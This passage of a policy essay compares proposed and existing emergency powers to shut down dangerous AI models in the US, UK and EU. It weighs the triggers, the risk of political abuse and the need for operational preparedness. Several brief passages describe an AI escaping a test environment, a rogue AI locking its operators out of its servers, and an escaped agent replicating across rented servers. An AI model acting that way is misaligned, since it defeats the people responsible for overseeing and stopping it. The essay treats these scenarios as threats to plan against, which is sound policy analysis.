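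On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third House proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It would require developers to have safety plans and report incidents. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

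This trigger doesn't require harm to have happened, so it would cover the capability jump and perhaps the unused jailbreak. But it is a standard, so a court would have little to check. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the bill's text, so they have time to decide who must determine that the danger exists and on what evidence. Publishing an outline first also lets critics be heard early, as the Maryland ventilator forums did.

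Senators have considered similar powers. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. The objection may have prevented the creation of a shutdown power that the Senate had barely debated. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act would instead let states adopt stronger rules. The difference matters in California, whose governor issued an executive order in September to advance a state kill switch.

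The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI far more capable than people and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would also create a cabinet department to police the industry. A ban restrains developers from the start, so nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to act. The hard decision is how to define superintelligence, and the new department would probably face the same disputes over test results that companies have had over their own thresholds.

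### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to give the government an emergency power over AI. In September 2026, the government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that superintelligences built in the United States would overwhelm even a country with a kill switch.

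That point is fair for a model running in Virginia, which a British minister cannot switch off, but much weaker for a model running in a British data centre or for British users' access to a foreign one. Without a specific power, ministers facing an AI emergency might have to consider using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which they avoided in 2020, and decide overnight whether its triple lock was met.

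The European Commission already has powers of this kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the EU added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act during negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared. The Act places extra duties on developers of models it classes as posing systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and the Commission can demand documents and test the model. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require the developer to restrict a model, recall it or withdraw it from the market.

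These powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts.

The European law handles some of the four events better than the American bill. The Commission does not have to wait for an incident, so it could act on a jailbreak or a capability jump, and developers of free models with systemic risk are not generally exempt. The warning also comes from a scientific panel, while the decision belongs to the Commission. But the procedure suits an investigation better than an emergency. The Commission may gather evidence, test the model and talk with the developer before it demands anything, and the Act sets no deadlines in hours.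 A recall order would also have little effect on copies people had already downloaded.

| Proposal or law | Main power | When it applies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary orders a shutdown or lesser step | After a covered incident | Introduced July 23, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Licensed private verifiers check developers' safety plans | Routinely, for models above 10²⁶ operations | Introduced July 23, not passed |
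| FRONTIER Act, revised | Amended version of the same oversight bill | As its final text provides | Put forward by Trahan in November, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety duties and an emergency power to stop models | Serious and immediate danger | Outline of November 19 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban, temporary pause and new department | From the start, without an emergency | Unveiled September 23, not passed |
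| Sobel amendment (UK) | Emergency power over AI for the government | An AI emergency | Government rejected a kill switch in September |
| EU AI Act | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | In force, enforceable since August 2 |

### The case for a statutory power

Supporters mostly argue that people should be able to stop a machine that is doing serious harm. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the Kill Switch Act as a commonsense way to keep humans in control. Jacobs adds that companies currently write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems.

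A company can already switch off a model on its own servers, and usually has good reason to do so when the model attacks someone. The argument for a legal power therefore depends on situations in which the company would leave the model running. It might doubt the evidence, fear losing customers to a rival, or underestimate harm to people who do not pay for its product. These reasons are plausible, although OpenAI disclosed the July incident itself. A legal duty could also help a company that wants to switch off its model, because the company could tell customers that the law required it.

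The June order is also an argument for a new statute. It showed that officials will restrict a model without a law written for the purpose, so if Congress doesn't pass one, they may use an old law that fits badly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) points out that Congress has left AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes. Even with its gaps, the Kill Switch Act would require a finding of an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. Officials needed none of these to issue the June order. Legislators would also have voted on the power in public before anyone used it. But this argument is persuasive only if officials cannot use the old laws instead.

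### Unclear triggers and political abuse

Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who may use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who may use them. It is less clear about what they would turn off and when, because its list of actions is open-ended and its definition of loss of control covers almost any unintended goal. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes the November proposals from California and Congress for relying on somebody to recognize an imminent catastrophe in time to act.

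A vague trigger also makes political abuse easier. Suppose a company's chatbot gives answers that embarrass the president a week before an election. The Secretary could search the company's records for a trivial loss of control and order a suspension "proportionate" to it. The company would probably win in court, but perhaps not until after the election. The threat of suspension alone might persuade other companies to change their chatbots' answers.

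The proportionality rule and the appeals court offer some protection, and officials can already threaten companies in other ways. But the president can dismiss every official who takes part in the decision. Requiring an independent evaluator to confirm the incident would make a pretext much harder to sustain. The law could also forbid orders based on a model's lawful speech, which would barely limit the government's response to a real emergency.

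In a different criticism, Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argues that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach is how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, not that an AI went rogue. If the breach was mainly a failure to seal a test environment, Subramanyam's containment rules would address it more directly than a shutdown power that takes effect after the damage. But containment can also fail, so the two measures are compatible.

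### When the switch itself causes harm

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. This could happen if someone attacked the switch, for example. If a single command can turn off a model that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, a hostile government would have a strong motive to send that command, perhaps by stealing an employee's password or forging an order from the Secretary.

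How much the bill would add to this danger depends on how companies carry it out. Companies can already turn off their own servers, and under the bill the government would send them orders rather than control the shutdown remotely. A company that only wrote down its existing shutdown procedure would create little new risk, but one that built a faster switch to obey orders within minutes would create more. The bill does not require companies to secure the mechanism or check that an order is genuine, though the Secretary might include such duties in the rules.

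The article opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its servers. An ordinary software switch might not work, and somebody would then have to cut the power or the network connection. The bill is least useful in the kind of emergency its supporters fear most, because it gives the Secretary no authority over electricity companies or network operators that do not run the model.

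Even a genuine shutdown order could do great harm if essential services had come to rely on the model. Suppose hospitals and payment systems have no backup, so that a needless shutdown does 50 units of harm and a missed danger does 100. By the earlier error calculation, officials should shut the model down only if the chance of danger is above 33 percent. This threshold rises as a country becomes more dependent on the model.

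The bill requires the Secretary to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing rules, but does not explicitly require this when the Secretary issues an order. A judge might still consider disruption when assessing whether an order is proportionate. TechTarget advises companies that buy AI services to account for possible interruptions now, in both their contracts and their plans. A law could require hospitals and other essential services to rehearse a day without their main AI model.

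### Preparing to use the power

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper from November 2025, examines how China is extending its general emergency framework, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. The paper proposes that AI companies' safety policies could supply the details of the first two phases, because they combine tests for dangerous abilities with protections planned in advance for each level of danger.

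Of those phases, the Kill Switch Act concentrates on response. Its main source of warning is a report that a company must file within 15 days of learning about an incident, which is far too slow for a model spreading between servers. Requiring a notice within an hour and a fuller report later would work better in an emergency. The bill also gives no procedure for recovery. It doesn't require anyone to decide what a company must prove before it may restart a model, which was one of the first questions members of Congress asked after the June order.

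Feldgoise and colleagues write that before issuing an order, officials must also work out where the incident is coming from, which measure will stop it with the least disruption, how to reach whoever controls that measure and how to check afterwards that it worked. Blocking an account might be enough to stop a malicious customer, while an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge could require action by several cloud and network companies at once.

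Suppose 100 copies of a model are running on rented servers and their number doubles every hour. If officials need six hours to find the companies that own the servers and get an answer, there will be 6,400 copies. If they already have a list of night-time contacts and can act within an hour, there will be 200. The legal authority is the same in both cases, but after six hours officials might have to shut down whole data centres, including everything else running in them.

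The government would therefore need a staffed emergency desk, a secure way for companies to confirm that an order is real, and regular exercises in which companies switch off a test system and restore it. Officials should publish how long each exercise took and what failed, leaving out details that would help an attacker. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* similarly describes the power as workable only if someone can recognize in real time that a model has crossed a threshold and then document the decision. Congress could let the Secretary order a full shutdown only if an exercise has succeeded within the past year, but allow the Secretary to suspend individual accounts at any time.
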